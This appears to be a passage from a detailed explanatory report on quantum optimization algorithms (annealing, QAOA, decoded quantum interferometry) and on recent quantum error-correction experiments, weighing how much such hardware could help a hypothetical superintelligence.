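| 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 0 | 5 | 2 |

The best division puts A and C in one group and B and D in the other. It counts twice because the groups can swap labels. No division cuts all five links, because A, B and C form a triangle and two of them must share a group. The same kind of conflict occurs in magnets called spin glasses, where each atom's spin points up or down and no arrangement satisfies every pair. Finding the best cut of a large network is as hard as any NP-complete problem. Scheduling and routing problems can be written in the same form by adding an energy penalty for every broken rule.

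### Slow change and the energy gap

Edward Farhi and colleagues proposed in 2000 that a quantum computer could solve such problems by changing its energy function slowly. Let u run from 0 to 1 during the computation, and let the Hamiltonian be

H(u) = −(1 − u)(X_A + X_B + X_C + X_D) + uE

where X_A flips the spin of A, and so on. At u = 0 the ground state is an equal superposition of all 16 assignments, which is easy to prepare. At u = 1 it is the best cut. By the adiabatic theorem, a system that starts in its ground state stays close to it if the Hamiltonian changes slowly enough.

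How slowly the evolution must run depends on the energy gap between the ground state and the next state it can reach. For the square with a diagonal, the gap starts at 4, falls to about 1.02 when u is near 0.65, and ends at 2. These figures count the two mirror-image versions of the best cut as one state, because the evolution treats them alike. The time required is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the smallest gap, so this example is easy.

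On hard instances the gap can become exponentially small. Two very different assignments may have almost the same energy, and late in the process the ground state may have to change from one to the other. That requires flipping many spins together, which has a tiny amplitude. Suppose the smallest gap for n spins is 2^(−n/2), and the run time grows as the inverse square of the gap, with a gap of 1 requiring a nanosecond. Fifty spins then take 13 days, and a hundred take 40 trillion years. Users usually don't know the gap in advance, so they can't tell how slowly to run the process.

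A quantum annealer follows the same procedure without the guarantee. It runs above absolute zero and often too quickly to stay in the ground state, so its user repeats the run many times and keeps the best result. Researchers hope that quantum effects will carry the system through barriers that simulated annealing would have to climb over. Experiments on disordered alloys had suggested such an effect, and *Quantum critical dynamics in a 5000-qubit programmable spin glass* (2022) reports reproducing it with thousands of qubits.

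Beating simulated annealing does not establish a quantum speedup. Lidar (2017), in *Demonstration of a scaling advantage for a quantum annealer over simulated annealing*, found problems on which a D-Wave quantum annealer scaled better than simulated annealing, but a program that imitates quantum annealing on an ordinary computer scaled better than both.

### D-Wave's simulated magnets

D-Wave's strongest claim is about physics, not optimization. In *Computational supremacy in quantum simulation* (2024 preprint, published in *Science* in 2025), King, Nocera and colleagues used annealers to simulate rapidly changing spin glasses. They gave the spins random couplings, started from the equal superposition, faded out the spin-flipping term within 7 or 20 nanoseconds, and measured which spins tended to point the same way. Their largest system had 567 qubits. The networks included square, cubic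 and diamond lattices, as well as bicliques, in which every spin in one half connects to every spin in the other.

The researchers checked the annealer's results for small systems against classical calculations on two supercomputers, and the typical difference in a standard measure of magnetic order was about 1%. The classical calculations used a matrix product state, which arranges the spins in a line, as DMRG does with the orbitals in FeMoco. The researchers extrapolated that this method would take millions of years per input on the Frontier supercomputer to match the annealer on the largest problems. They couldn't check those cases directly, so they checked that magnetic order spread with annealing time at the rate theory predicts.

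A line of spins represents a three-dimensional lattice poorly, and two groups soon did better with other methods. *Dynamics of disordered quantum systems with two- and three-dimensional tensor networks* (Tindall, Mello and colleagues, 2025) used small tables of numbers connected in the same pattern as the lattice. Its errors were well below the annealer's on square lattices wrapped into cylinders and on diamond lattices, and about equal to the annealer's on cubic lattices. For a fixed annealing time, the amount of computation grew only in proportion to the number of spins. *Challenging the Quantum Advantage Frontier with Large-Scale Classical Simulations of Annealing Dynamics* (Mauron and Carleo, 2025) used a compact formula for the amplitudes to simulate diamond lattices of up to 128 spins, but only for the shortest annealing time.

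King, Nocera and colleagues (2025), in their comment on the Tindall paper, noted that neither group had simulated bicliques, where methods that rely on nearby connections fail, or couplings of exactly +1 or −1, which make correlations spread faster. Neither had calculated correlations among four spins. King and colleagues had meanwhile run the annealer for up to 40 nanoseconds and on as many as 3,367 qubits. They also objected that the tensor-network tests in three dimensions stopped at 54 qubits. Tindall and colleagues later added a 192-qubit diamond lattice, on which their results converged as they enlarged the tables. In tests with up to 900 qubits, they also found that indirect measures of error stopped growing beyond about 100 qubits.

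*Science* published the tensor-network paper in 2026. That August, Physics World ran an article by Hernández (2026) headlined *No quantum advantage (yet) in the world of tensor networks*. The headline is fair for the lattices that Tindall and colleagues simulated, but it goes too far for the bicliques and the longest runs, where nobody has matched the annealer. Even there, the annealer is good at reproducing how a magnet behaves, which is a different task from finding the magnet's lowest energy.

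### Good solutions instead of the best

Munoz Bauza and Lidar (2024), in *Scaling Advantage in Approximate Optimization with Quantum Annealing*, tested optimization directly by measuring how long a solver needs for a 99% chance of getting within a given percentage of the lowest energy. If the lowest energy is −1,000, a 1% tolerance accepts −990. The problems were random spin glasses on a nearly flat network of 142 to 1,322 variables, with 125 instances of each size. Each variable was encoded in three qubits, whose majority value was taken as the result, and a fourth that kept them aligned. They call each group of four a logical qubit, but the scheme suppresses only some errors and falls well short of full error correction.

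The baseline, parallel tempering with cluster moves, was the best general classical method known for such problems. It simulates copies of the system at several temperatures and swaps them between temperatures. The table shows how running time grows with the number of variables, N.

| Tolerance | Annealer | Parallel tempering |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | N^1.69 | N^1.93 |
| 1.25% | N^1.15 | N^1.87 |

At a tolerance of 1.25%, doubling the problem size multiplied the annealer's run time by 2.2 and that of parallel tempering, the classical program, by 3.7. At tolerances well below 1%, parallel tempering scaled better. The annealer's times exclude programming the machine and reading out the answer. Readout can take 200 microseconds per sample, while the anneals lasted between 0.5 and 27 microseconds.

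Pawłowski, Tarasiuk and colleagues (2025), in *Toward quantum scaling advantage in approximate optimization*, ran the same instances on a graphics processor with another classical method, simulated bifurcation. This method treats the variables as particles that all move at once and gradually settle at +1 or −1. For the annealer, they counted only computing time. At tolerances up to about 1%, simulated bifurcation scaled at least as well as the annealer, even with all its own overheads included. At 1.25%, it did so when they counted only computing time for both. They then tested instances with up to 38,320 variables, far more than any annealer can hold, and found that growth rates fitted to the small instances were unreliable.

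Their own results show one possible advantage for the annealer, which scaled better than simulated bifurcation on three-dimensional spin glasses when they counted only annealing time. Programming and readout times currently cancel this advantage, but faster electronics might recover it. Munoz Bauza and Lidar themselves expect no more than a polynomial speedup, since even approximate optimization can be NP-hard.

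### QAOA, one layer at a time

The quantum approximate optimization algorithm (QAOA), which Farhi and others proposed in 2014, runs on a gate-based quantum computer. It starts from the equal superposition and applies one or more layers, each with two settings, γ and β:

1. Multiply the amplitude of every assignment by e^(−iγ × links cut). This changes no probabilities, but assignments with different cuts now have amplitudes that point in different directions.
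2. Rotate every qubit by the same amount, so that |0⟩ becomes cos β |0⟩ − i sin β |1⟩ and likewise with 0 and 1 exchanged. This mixes the amplitude of each assignment with those of its neighbors, and the differences from step 1 decide which ones add up.

For the square with a diagonal, the settings that give the largest average cut with one layer are about γ = 0.57 and β = 0.31 radians. The probabilities become:

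| Links cut | Random guess | One layer of QAOA |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12.5% | 33% |
| 3 | 50% | 61% |
| 2 | 25% | 5% |
| 0 | 12.5% | 1% |

The average rises from 2.5 links to 3.24. With many layers and small, gradually changing settings, QAOA reproduces the slow evolution of an adiabatic computer, so it will always find the best cut if it has enough layers, but a useful algorithm has to work with few layers.

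Two studies suggest that a moderate number of layers may be enough to compete on problems with little structure. Ruslan Shaydulin and colleagues simulated QAOA on classical computers for low-autocorrelation binary sequences, which are strings of +1 and −1 that match shifted copies of themselves as little as possible and are useful in radar. They simulated sequences of up to 40 symbols and fitted the growth in running time. The other study, included in a compendium by Kammerlander and colleagues, concerns random formulas with eight variables in each condition, close to the point where solutions become rare.

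| Problem | Best classical heuristic compared | QAOA | QAOA with amplitude amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary sequences | 1.34ⁿ | 1.46ⁿ (12 layers) | 1.21ⁿ |
| Random formulas | 1.25ⁿ | 1.23ⁿ (14 layers) | 1.11ⁿ |

At n = 100, the difference between 1.34ⁿ and 1.21ⁿ is a factor of about 27,000. But most of the gain comes from amplitude amplification, which can also speed up randomized classical programs. If many short runs of the classical heuristics are about as productive as one long run, amplification would reduce their growth to 1.16ⁿ on the sequences, which beats QAOA, and to 1.12ⁿ on the formulas, which nearly matches it. A fair test would therefore compare QAOA with an amplified version of the best classical heuristic.

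The growth rates were also fitted to small or medium problems. On the binary sequences, the benefit of extra layers leveled off, perhaps because of how the researchers chose the settings. For the formulas, Kammerlander and colleagues cite an estimate that an error-corrected machine would overtake the classical solver at 179 variables, where a run would take about 15 hours. The machine would need 74 million physical qubits, roughly 80 times as many as Gidney's design for breaking RSA-2048.

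### Barren plateaus

QAOA is a variational circuit because a classical computer usually tunes its settings, changing them slightly and measuring the average energy after each change. Jarrod McClean and colleagues showed in 2018 that this tuning fails for circuits with many qubits and little structure. The average energy is nearly flat over almost the whole range of settings, and its slopes shrink exponentially as qubits are added. They called this a barren plateau.

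If a typical slope in a circuit of n qubits is 2^(−n/2), distinguishing it from random noise takes about 2ⁿ runs. For 50 qubits, a machine that completed a million runs a second would need about 36 years to determine which way to adjust one setting. A superintelligence could not avoid this by analyzing the data better, because data from far fewer runs would contain almost no information about the direction.

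Researchers responded by designing circuits that provably have no barren plateaus. Marco Cerezo and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that what usually prevents the plateau also makes the circuit easy to simulate. Suppose QAOA runs on a network of n points, each connected to every other. The points are interchangeable, so the state depends only on how many are in each group, and the circuit uses n + 1 dimensions instead of 2ⁿ. This makes the slopes large enough to measure, but it also lets a classical program simulate the circuit by tracking n + 1 numbers. In some other cases, the classical program first needs data from a quantum computer and can then do all the training alone.

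Cerezo and colleagues checked this against the standard families of circuits but did not prove that it holds for every one. They allow for exceptions, including circuits that start from unusually good settings. QAOA can sometimes avoid training by reusing settings from smaller instances, as in the study of binary sequences. A superintelligence might be good at calculating such settings in advance.

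### Optimization as decoding

Jordan, Shutty and colleagues (2024), in *Optimization by Decoded Quantum Interferometry*, took a different approach, which needs no tuning by trial and error. Their algorithm, DQI, makes the amplitude of every possible solution depend directly on how good the solution is. For the square with a diagonal, it works like this:

1. Prepare a superposition of six patterns, consisting of "no link" and each of the five single links, with a minus sign on the links.
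2. In a second register, mark the points that touch an odd number of the pattern's links. The link AB marks A and B.
3. Work out from the marked points which link it was, and use the answer to reset the first register to zero. If a record of the link remained there, amplitudes from different links could not interfere.
4. Apply Hadamard gates to the second register and measure it.

The Hadamard gates turn each link into a positive contribution to every assignment that cuts it and a negative contribution to every other. With the best weights in step 1, the amplitude of an assignment is proportional to

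0.86 + 0.23 × (links cut − links not cut)

The measurement then gives the best cut with probability 30%, and the average is 3.17 links, slightly below one layer of QAOA.

Patterns with more links would favor good cuts more strongly, but step 3 prevents this because different patterns can leave the same marks. The links AB and BC together touch B twice, so they mark only A and C, as the link AC does alone. Working out the pattern from the marks is the same task as decoding an error-correcting code, where a receiver infers from the failed checks which errors occurred. The more errors the decoder can handle, the better DQI's solutions are.

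For Max-Cut, the limit is about half the length of the network's shortest loop. Beating random guessing by a fixed percentage on large networks requires that loop to contain a fixed share of all the links. Such a network is almost a tree, so an ordinary computer can easily find its best cut. Ojas Parekh reached the corresponding conclusion in the 2025 paper *No Quantum Advantage in Decoded Quantum Interferometry for MaxCut*.

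### Optimal polynomial intersection

DQI does much better when the code has an efficient decoder that can correct many errors. Its best case is optimal polynomial intersection, which is curve fitting with whole numbers modulo a prime. Each of m points has a list of allowed values, and the task is to find a polynomial with n coefficients that takes an allowed value at as many points as possible.

Suppose there are 1,000 points, the polynomial has 100 coefficients, and half of all values are allowed at each point. The best efficient classical method known, due to Eugene Prange, chooses allowed values at 100 of the points, which determines the polynomial. The other 900 points then come out right half the time by luck, for a total of about 550. If the decoder can correct a fraction a of errors, the share of points that DQI gets right is

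½ + √(a(1 − a))

The code here is a Reed–Solomon code, a type also used to protect data on CDs and in QR codes. Its standard decoder corrects n/2 = 50 errors. With a = 0.05, the formula gives 0.718, or about 718 points.

No known classical method reaches 718 in a reasonable time. Simulated annealing does no better than Prange's method, because changing even one coefficient of the polynomial scrambles its values at every point. As with factoring, nobody has proved that a fast classical method doesn't exist, and this problem has been studied far less. One reason for caution is that Jordan and colleagues also applied DQI to sparse parity equations without algebraic structure, then wrote a specialized classical program that beat it.

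The problem may nevertheless be one of the first on which an error-corrected quantum computer beats classical ones with an answer anyone can check. Kammerlander and colleagues report an estimate of 5.72 million Toffoli gates for an instance that classical computers cannot solve, less than a tenth of what breaking a 256-bit elliptic curve would take. At 170 microseconds per gate, the computation would take about 16 minutes. The proposal uses about 58 points per coefficient, which reduces DQI's lead over Prange's method. If half the values are allowed at each point, DQI would get about 59% of the points right and Prange's method 51%.

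Related versions replace the ordinary number line with a curve. The Hermitian curve reduces the qubits needed for each number by about a third, and at the best setting DQI satisfies roughly 40% more conditions than Prange's method. *COFI-DQI* (Matthews and Shapiro, 2026) extends this to several other families of curves, some of which need fewer quantum resources or allow more conditions. These results add to the problems with an apparent quantum advantage, but the new problems are also about polynomials and codes. Kammerlander and colleagues list coding theory and cryptography as the applications of the original problem.

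### Quartic speedups for hidden patterns

Another group of algorithms finds faint patterns in noisy data. In the planted noisy k-XOR problem, the data is a long list of clues about a hidden string of n bits. Each clue is a claim about whether a particular set of k bits contains an odd number of 1s, and it has only, say, a 60% chance of being right. The simplest task is to tell such a list from one where the claims are decided by coin flips. Tensor principal component analysis is a similar problem, but the faint pattern is in a table of numbers with three or more indices instead of just rows and columns.

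When there are too few clues for fast methods, the standard classical approach combines clues that share bits. It builds a matrix with about n^ℓ rows, one for each group of ℓ of the n bits. If the clues come from a hidden string, the matrix's largest eigenvalue is unusually large. With a larger ℓ, the method can find fainter patterns, but it takes about n^ℓ steps.

A quantum computer can represent this matrix with about ℓ log n qubits and read the eigenvalue by phase estimation. From a random starting state, the chance of success would be about 1 in n^ℓ, so amplitude amplification would need about n^(ℓ/2) runs. The algorithm instead builds its starting state from the clues. Because the hidden pattern influenced those clues, the chance of success rises to about 1 in n^(ℓ/2), and amplification needs only about n^(ℓ/4) runs. A classical program does not get a comparable benefit from the same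 starting state.

The speedup is therefore quartic for large ℓ, but each run also takes many steps. In a related problem, finding communities in a network whose links each join p points, a run takes about nᵖ steps. With n = 100, p = 4 and ℓ = 8, the classical method takes about 10¹⁶ steps and the quantum one 10⁴ × 10⁸ = 10¹², a much smaller gain than quartic. With ℓ = 16 the figures are 10³² and 10¹⁶, which is a quadratic gain, but the problem is then out of reach for both machines. Smaller overheads would help, and the quantum method also uses much less memory.

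Kammerlander and colleagues note that a recent classical algorithm reduces the quantum advantage for k-XOR from quartic to quadratic when k is large enough. The advantage is still quartic for small k, which includes most of the usual test cases. If the quartic advantage holds up, its clearest use is attacking certain cryptographic schemes built on sparse parity equations. The standard lattice-based systems use dense equations, which these quantum algorithms do not solve any faster.

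### Scheduling, routing and chip layout

Nothing suggests that most ordinary planning problems contain structure of these kinds. The rules in a crew schedule come from labor contracts and aircraft types, and the distances in a delivery problem come from roads. Rewriting such rules as parity equations does not produce a code that is easy to decode. Francesc Sabater and colleagues have begun to adapt DQI to industrial planning problems, but they would need an efficient decoder for the code that each problem produces.

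The structure in planning problems tends to help classical solvers. Nearby deliveries usually belong on the same route, and a conflict in one week's schedule seldom affects the next month's. In 2006 a classical program found a provably shortest tour of 85,900 locations from a chip-manufacturing problem, although the number of possible tours has hundreds of thousands of digits. Kammerlander and colleagues give another example, in which the task is to find the largest set of points with no links between them in a random network. For a network of n points, branch-and-bound solvers, which discard whole groups of solutions at once, take about 2^(0.03n) steps. For 1,000 points that is about a billion steps, which an ordinary computer can manage.

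The main quantum candidates for more general problems are short-path algorithms. They skip most of the slow change in an adiabatic computation. They jump first to an intermediate ground state that slightly favors good solutions, and then to the best solution. In one set of small tests, the work grew as about 2^(0.43n), compared with 2^(0.5n) for Grover's algorithm. For some problems, including choosing unlinked points in networks where every point has the same large number of links, the proven speedup over known classical algorithms is more than quadratic. François Le Gall and Suguru Tamaki have since found classical algorithms with similar gains for several of the original examples. Nobody has shown a more than quadratic advantage over the best classical solvers on typical instances that researchers can generate.

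For planning problems without special structure, a superintelligence would gain little from quantum hardware beyond Grover's quadratic speedup, and often not even that once the slowness of quantum gates is included. If a classical program can prove that its delivery plan is within 1% of the shortest possible, no solver, including a perfect quantum computer, could shorten the routes by more than 1%. A superintelligence might save far more by predicting demand correctly or moving the warehouse, since either would change the problem being solved.

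Other problems leave more room for improvement. For Max-Cut, an efficient classical algorithm by Michel Goemans and David Williamson always cuts at least 87.8% as many links as the best division. If a well-known conjecture is true, guaranteeing more on every network is NP-hard, so a quantum computer probably couldn't do it efficiently. Particular networks may still be easier, and a superintelligence could look for hidden structure in them. It could also start with codes that have very good decoders and work out which optimization problems they correspond to, as Kammerlander and colleagues suggest.

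## Error correction and progress toward large machines

Nobody has yet built the error-corrected machines that the best quantum algorithms need. Sandia National Laboratories' *In the Mountain West, a quantum computing collaboration announces major results* reports that two-qubit gates on Helios, Quantinuum's trapped-ion computer, succeed 99.921% of the time, which means about one in 1,300 fails. The FeMoco calculation needs about a billion Toffoli gates. By late 2026, experiments had shown that error correction can protect a stored qubit very well, but computing with many protected qubits at once was much less advanced.

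### Finding errors without reading the data

A quantum computer cannot copy an unknown qubit's state, but it can encode that state across several qubits. In the simplest example, α|0⟩ + β|1⟩ becomes α|000⟩ + β|111⟩. Measuring any of the three qubits would destroy the superposition, so the computer uses extra qubits to measure whether the first two agree and whether the last two agree. Both terms of the superposition give the same answers, so these measurements reveal nothing about α and β and leave them unchanged.

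| Error | Do qubits 1 and 2 agree? | Do qubits 2 and 3 agree? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Yes |
| Qubit 1 flipped | No | Yes |
| Qubit 2 flipped | No | No |
| Qubit 3 flipped | Yes | No |

Most real errors are small. A stray field might turn a qubit slightly, which gives the flipped state a small amplitude δ. Running the checks then either returns the qubit to its correct state, with probability 1 − δ², or flips it completely, with probability δ². If it flips, the results of the checks show which qubit it was.

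This code doesn't detect phase flips, so practical codes add a second set of checks for them. In the triangular color code, data qubits sit at the corners of honeycomb tiles, and each tile has one check for bit flips and one for phase flips. The smallest version has seven data qubits, three tiles and a code distance of 3. A code of distance d can correct any (d − 1)/2 errors.

### The threshold theorem

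Every error check uses extra gates and qubits, which can themselves fail. In the late 1990s, several groups of theorists proved that error correction still removes errors faster than it introduces them if the physical error rate is below a certain threshold. A quantum computer can then run arbitrarily long computations, and the number of extra qubits grows only slowly with their length.

The original argument relies on encoding the data in layers. Suppose a block of qubits can correct any single error, but 100 different pairs of errors can make it fail. If each part fails with probability p, the block fails with probability of about 100p². For p = 0.1%, that is 0.01%. Building a larger block out of these blocks lowers the failure rate to one in a million, and a third layer lowers it to one in 10 billion. For p = 2%, the first layer raises the error rate to 4% and the second raises it to 16%.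 The threshold in this example is 1%, but each code has its own. Quantinuum's *Real Time Error Correction at Increased Scale* points out that a faster processor does not help a machine whose error rate is above its code's threshold. The proofs also assume that errors strike different qubits more or less independently.

Color codes and surface codes grow by adding tiles instead of layers. Defeating a code of distance d takes at least (d + 1)/2 errors, so the logical error rate is roughly proportional to

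(p / p_th)^((d+1)/2)

where p_th is the threshold. The distance goes up by 2 at each step, and each step divides the logical error rate by the same factor, Λ = p_th / p.

### Quantinuum's color-code experiment

Lavasani, Reed and colleagues (2026) report the largest factor so far in *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold*. They prepared a logical qubit in a known state on Helios, ran 20 cycles of checks, read the qubit out and used a classical program to work out whether errors had changed it.

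| Code distance | Data qubits | Data and check qubits | Runs | Failures | Errors per million cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 13 | 15,840 | 178 | 550 |
| 5 | 19 | 37 | 21,600 | 17 | 38 |
| 7 | 37 | 73 | 29,000 | 3 | 5 |

Fitting all three rows gives a 12-fold reduction in errors per step, give or take 2 or 3. The first step reduced errors about 14-fold and the second about 8-fold, but the last row is based on only three failures.

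Part of the improvement came from reducing leakage. Each barium ion stores 0 and 1 in two of its energy levels but can slip into six nearby ones, after which it spreads errors to every ion it interacts with. Lavasani and colleagues used laser pulses to push leaked ions back while the machine was cooling and moving them, so the pulses added no extra time. They reduced logical errors fourfold at distance 3 and eightfold at distance 5.

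A logical qubit that fails only once in a trillion cycles would need a code distance of 19 or 21. Dividing an error rate of 5 in a million by 12 six times gives 1.7 in a trillion, and a seventh division gives 0.14 in a trillion. A color code of distance d has (3d² + 1)/4 data qubits, which comes to 271 or 331 at these distances. A hundred logical qubits would need about 27,000 to 33,000, in line with Quantinuum's projection of about 30,000, which The Vanguard USA (2026) reports.

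That count appears to leave out the check qubits. The experiment used 36 of them for 37 data qubits, and at the same ratio a hundred logical qubits would need 54,000 to 66,000 ions. The machine could use fewer ions by reusing each check qubit for several tiles in turn, but each cycle would take longer.

Quantinuum also estimates that a competing superconducting system would need around 900,000 qubits for the same task, according to Live Science's *A new record in quantum error correction*. One can reproduce that figure from the error rate of Google's Willow chip, which at its best makes about 772 errors per million cycles at distance 7. Each step up in distance roughly halves that rate, so reaching one error in a trillion cycles would take about 30 steps and 9,000 physical qubits per logical qubit, this time including check qubits. The comparison is fair for Willow as it is, but modestly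 better qubits would change it greatly. Gidney's design for breaking RSA-2048 assumes better superconducting qubits and needs at most 1,352 physical qubits per logical qubit.

The extrapolation for ions depends on several assumptions:

- **The factor stays near 12.** The decoder that gave this factor is generally too slow to use during a computation. One of the faster decoders gave a factor of 7, which would mean about eight more steps and 397 data qubits.
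- **No rare event damages many qubits at once.** In 2024 Google ran a simpler code at large distances and found bursts of errors about once an hour, or every 3 billion cycles, which larger codes did not suppress. Lavasani and colleagues saw no sign of long-lasting correlations, but their distance-7 runs covered only 580,000 cycles.
- **Ions remain as reliable in a machine 300 times larger.** By their estimate, 36% of the errors that limit the factor already arise while ions wait or move.

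### Storage and computation

A computer must also perform operations on its protected qubits, and Lavasani and colleagues tested this with random sequences of two-qubit Clifford gates. The error rate per million gates was about 950 without encoding, 700 at distance 3 and 70 at distance 5. They could not test distance 7 because two logical qubits of that size need 146 ions and Helios has 98. The Vanguard USA reports that Steven Flammia of Virginia Tech, who was not involved, called the work an impressive advance but said it remains to be seen whether error rates stay as low in more complex operations.

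A useful machine also needs magic states to perform gates outside the Clifford set. Quantinuum has separately made such states at distance 3 with 28 qubits. Nobody has yet shown that the errors in these states fall as a color code grows, which Lavasani and colleagues identify as the main missing result.

Using a magic state also requires fast decoding, because the next gate has to wait for a corrected measurement result. *TCBP-JOBS* (2026) describes what happens if decoding falls behind. Suppose the decoder takes 10% longer to process a cycle than the machine takes to run one. While the machine waits for a result, it has to keep running checks, which produce more data for the decoder. Each wait is therefore 10% longer than the last, and after 100 such gates a wait is about 14,000 times as long as the first.

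In December 2026 Quantinuum (2026) announced a computation on Helios that graphics processors decoded as it ran. The computation branched seven times based on measurements, giving 128 possible paths. One of its two codes holds eight logical qubits in 30 physical ones and is unusually hard to decode. In a separate test, live decoding reduced the error rate from 10.79% to 0.719% per layer of operations. At the lower rate, about half of all runs would still contain an error after 100 layers. A layer includes more work than a storage cycle, so this rate is not directly comparable with the storage error rate of 5 in a million.

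Better codes could reduce the number of physical qubits needed. *Experimental validation of a compact fault-tolerant architecture for trapped ions* (Berthusen, Lavasani and colleagues, September 2026) reports a code called Helix with about 46 errors per million cycles for each logical qubit. This error rate is close to that of the distance-5 color code, but Helix uses about 10 physical qubits per logical qubit instead of 19.

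### IBM's 70 logical qubits

On July 30, 2026, IBM (2026) and the University of Chicago announced a computation with 70 logical qubits, 2,415 two-qubit operations and 468 T gates. The machine produced random samples from a circuit in about 15 minutes. IBM said the task was beyond the practical reach of classical computers.

Within weeks, Manabe, Gu and Pan calculated the probabilities of all 2,051 published samples in 37 minutes on 256 graphics processors (*Classical Simulation and Design Frontiers for IBM's Doped Clifford Sampling Experiment*, 2026). Because the qubits formed a line and each gate joined only neighbors, a program can work along the line from one end, one qubit at a time, instead of following all 70 qubits forward through time. The largest table it has to hold contains 2³⁵ entries, compared with 2⁴³ for the method IBM's search had found.

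The IBM team then replaced the line with a ring, which removes this shortcut. The revised paper, *Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity* (Martiel, Chung and colleagues, 2026), describes a circuit with 314 T gates and 64 logical qubits encoded in 76 physical ones. The three researchers who did the simulation are among its co-authors. Manabe and colleagues judge the new circuit out of reach of the exact methods they considered, though other methods may yet succeed.

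IBM's machine only detected errors and threw away the affected runs, although IBM called this error correction. It kept about one run in 2,600. A circuit twice as large would keep roughly one in 7 million, so the method does not scale, as Martiel and colleagues acknowledge. *Scalable logical qubits* (2026) notes that people use "logical qubit" for many different things and suggests asking whether adding physical qubits would lower the error rate further. The single logical qubit on Helios meets that standard, but IBM's 70 qubits do not.

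Neutral-atom machines have progressed similarly. An earlier experiment ran circuits with 48 logical qubits on up to 280 atoms, according to *Practical Error Suppression and Mitigation for Reliable Quantum Computing* (2026). In 2025 a Harvard-led team used up to 448 atoms to show all the main parts of an error-corrected computer, including repeated correction and logical gates.

| Machine | Physical qubits | Task | Result | Not shown |
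|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willow, Google, 2024 | 105 | Storage | About 1,430 errors per million cycles, later 772, roughly halving with each step | Logical gates with similar protection |
| Harvard-led team, 2025 | Up to 448 | Storage and computation | Errors about halved with a larger code, over four cycles | Error rates low enough for long computations |
| IBM and Chicago, July 2026 | 97, later 76 | Computation | Fidelity of at least 28%, later 35%, in the runs it kept | Correction of errors instead of discarding runs |
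| Helios, October 2026 | 98 | Storage, some gates | 5 errors per million cycles, and about 70 per million Clifford gates | Magic states, live decoding, distance-7 gates |
| Helios, December 2026 | 98 | Computation | 0.719% errors per layer | Error rates that fall as the code grows |

### How far the machines are from useful work

*Strategic Plan for Neutral Atom Quantum Computation* (2026) measures progress by the number of quantum operations a machine can complete. Recent sampling experiments used a few thousand. Some specialized simulations might become worthwhile with a million to a billion operations, while chemistry and code-breaking need a billion to a trillion.

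Google's elliptic-curve circuit uses 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates. If each gate took one cycle, there would be about 10¹¹ opportunities for a logical error, so an error rate of one in a trillion would be good enough. At 271 data qubits each, the logical qubits would need about 325,000 ions, over 3,000 times as many as Helios has, plus more qubits for checks and magic states. This is consistent with a statement by Robin Blume-Kohout, a director of Sandia's Quantum Performance Lab, in the October press release from Quantinuum (2026). He said a scaled-up version could become reliable enough for useful work with less than a million physical qubits.

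Ion machines would also be slow. With a cycle of 5 milliseconds and one Toffoli gate per cycle, the elliptic-curve attack would take five days, the FeMoco calculation two months and breaking RSA-2048 about a year. Codes that store more data per qubit and machines that run gates in parallel could improve on these figures. The smaller estimates for neutral atoms and cat qubits are based on such improvements.

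### Target dates and outside assessments

Quantinuum says that Apollo, its first fully error-corrected computer, will be available by 2029. It plans an intermediate machine called Sol with hundreds of physical qubits, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Quantinuum Unveils Roadmap to Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computing by 2030*. Quantinuum's *Technical perspective* gives Apollo's target as one logical error in a million operations and suggests that one in 10 billion may be possible. One in a million would be far too high for code-breaking or FeMoco. IBM announced in June 2025 that it would build a machine with 200 logical qubits and 100 million gates by 2029. That is enough gates for the elliptic-curve attack, but only a sixth of the logical qubits it needs. IonQ, another ion-trap company, has promised 2 million physical qubits by 2030.

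These companies use such dates to sell shares and computing time. Quantinuum warns investors in its release that its results may not carry over to larger machines or to computation, and that Apollo may arrive late or not at all.

Independent experts have been more cautious. In the Global Risk Institute's 2024 survey, 32 specialists estimated the chance that by 2034 a quantum computer could break RSA-2048 within a day. Their estimates averaged between 19% and 34%, depending on how one reads the ranges they gave. The survey came before the sharp drop in the estimated number of qubits needed and the 2026 results on Helios, so a new one would probably give higher numbers.

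The US defense research agency DARPA is checking the companies' plans through its Quantum Benchmarking Initiative, which aims to determine whether any design could, by 2033, produce more value than it costs to run. Companies first describe such a machine, then defend a detailed plan for building it, and finally let government teams test their hardware. DARPA had moved 11 companies to the second stage by November 2025. Passing a stage means reviewers found the plan credible, which is weaker evidence than a working machine. The US Energy Department has named eight scientific problems for judging the first error-corrected computers, The Vanguard USA reports.

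Error-correction checks turn small drifts in a quantum computer's state into definite flips that a classical program can track, and nobody has to set the state's continuous amplitudes one by one. This weakens the physicist Mikhail Dyakonov's argument that engineers could never control the astronomical number of amplitudes in a useful machine. His objection is stronger as a warning about engineering, since each physical qubit still needs precise control.

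The mathematician Gil Kalai of the Hebrew University argues more specifically that noisy devices without error correction are computationally very weak, too weak to produce the high-quality states that error correction needs to get started. He also argues that noise in entangled systems is correlated in ways that defeat error-correcting codes. If he is right, good logical qubits will not appear. Willow and Helios count strongly against this, because both made fewer errors as their codes grew, and Blume-Kohout estimates that the logical qubit on Helios is nearly 100 times better than its physical parts. A weaker doubt remains, because correlated noise could still keep error rates from falling below some level that nobody has yet been able to measure.

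### Which obstacles more intelligence could remove

The obstacles differ between types of machine. Superconducting chips work at about a hundredth of a degree above absolute zero, and the cables that control the qubits carry heat into the refrigerator. A million qubits would need far more wiring than one refrigerator can hold today, so companies are working on electronics that work at low temperatures and on links between refrigerators. Manufacturing variations also give each qubit slightly different properties, and a few bad qubits can weaken a whole error-correcting code.

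Ion traps need less extreme cooling. Helios runs at about 15 kelvin, according to t3n's *Ionen statt Supraleiter*. But it has only eight zones for gates, so most ions are waiting or moving at any given time. A larger machine needs many more zones, each with its own laser light and detectors. Neutral atoms are easier to gather in large numbers, but they can escape from their traps, and the machine has to detect and replace the lost ones. In 2025, a Harvard team maintained about 3,000 trapped atoms for more than two hours by continually adding new ones. Both ion and neutral-atom machines also have slow cycles.

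A superintelligence could probably help most by making better use of existing hardware. Quantinuum's researchers cut storage errors on their Helios machine tenfold between September and October 2026, mainly by switching to a different code that uses more qubits. The checks also revealed a mistake in how Helios tracked its qubits' phases, which the team fixed in software. Better codes, circuits, calibration and decoders could reduce the number of qubits a machine needs, and AI systems already contribute to some of these.

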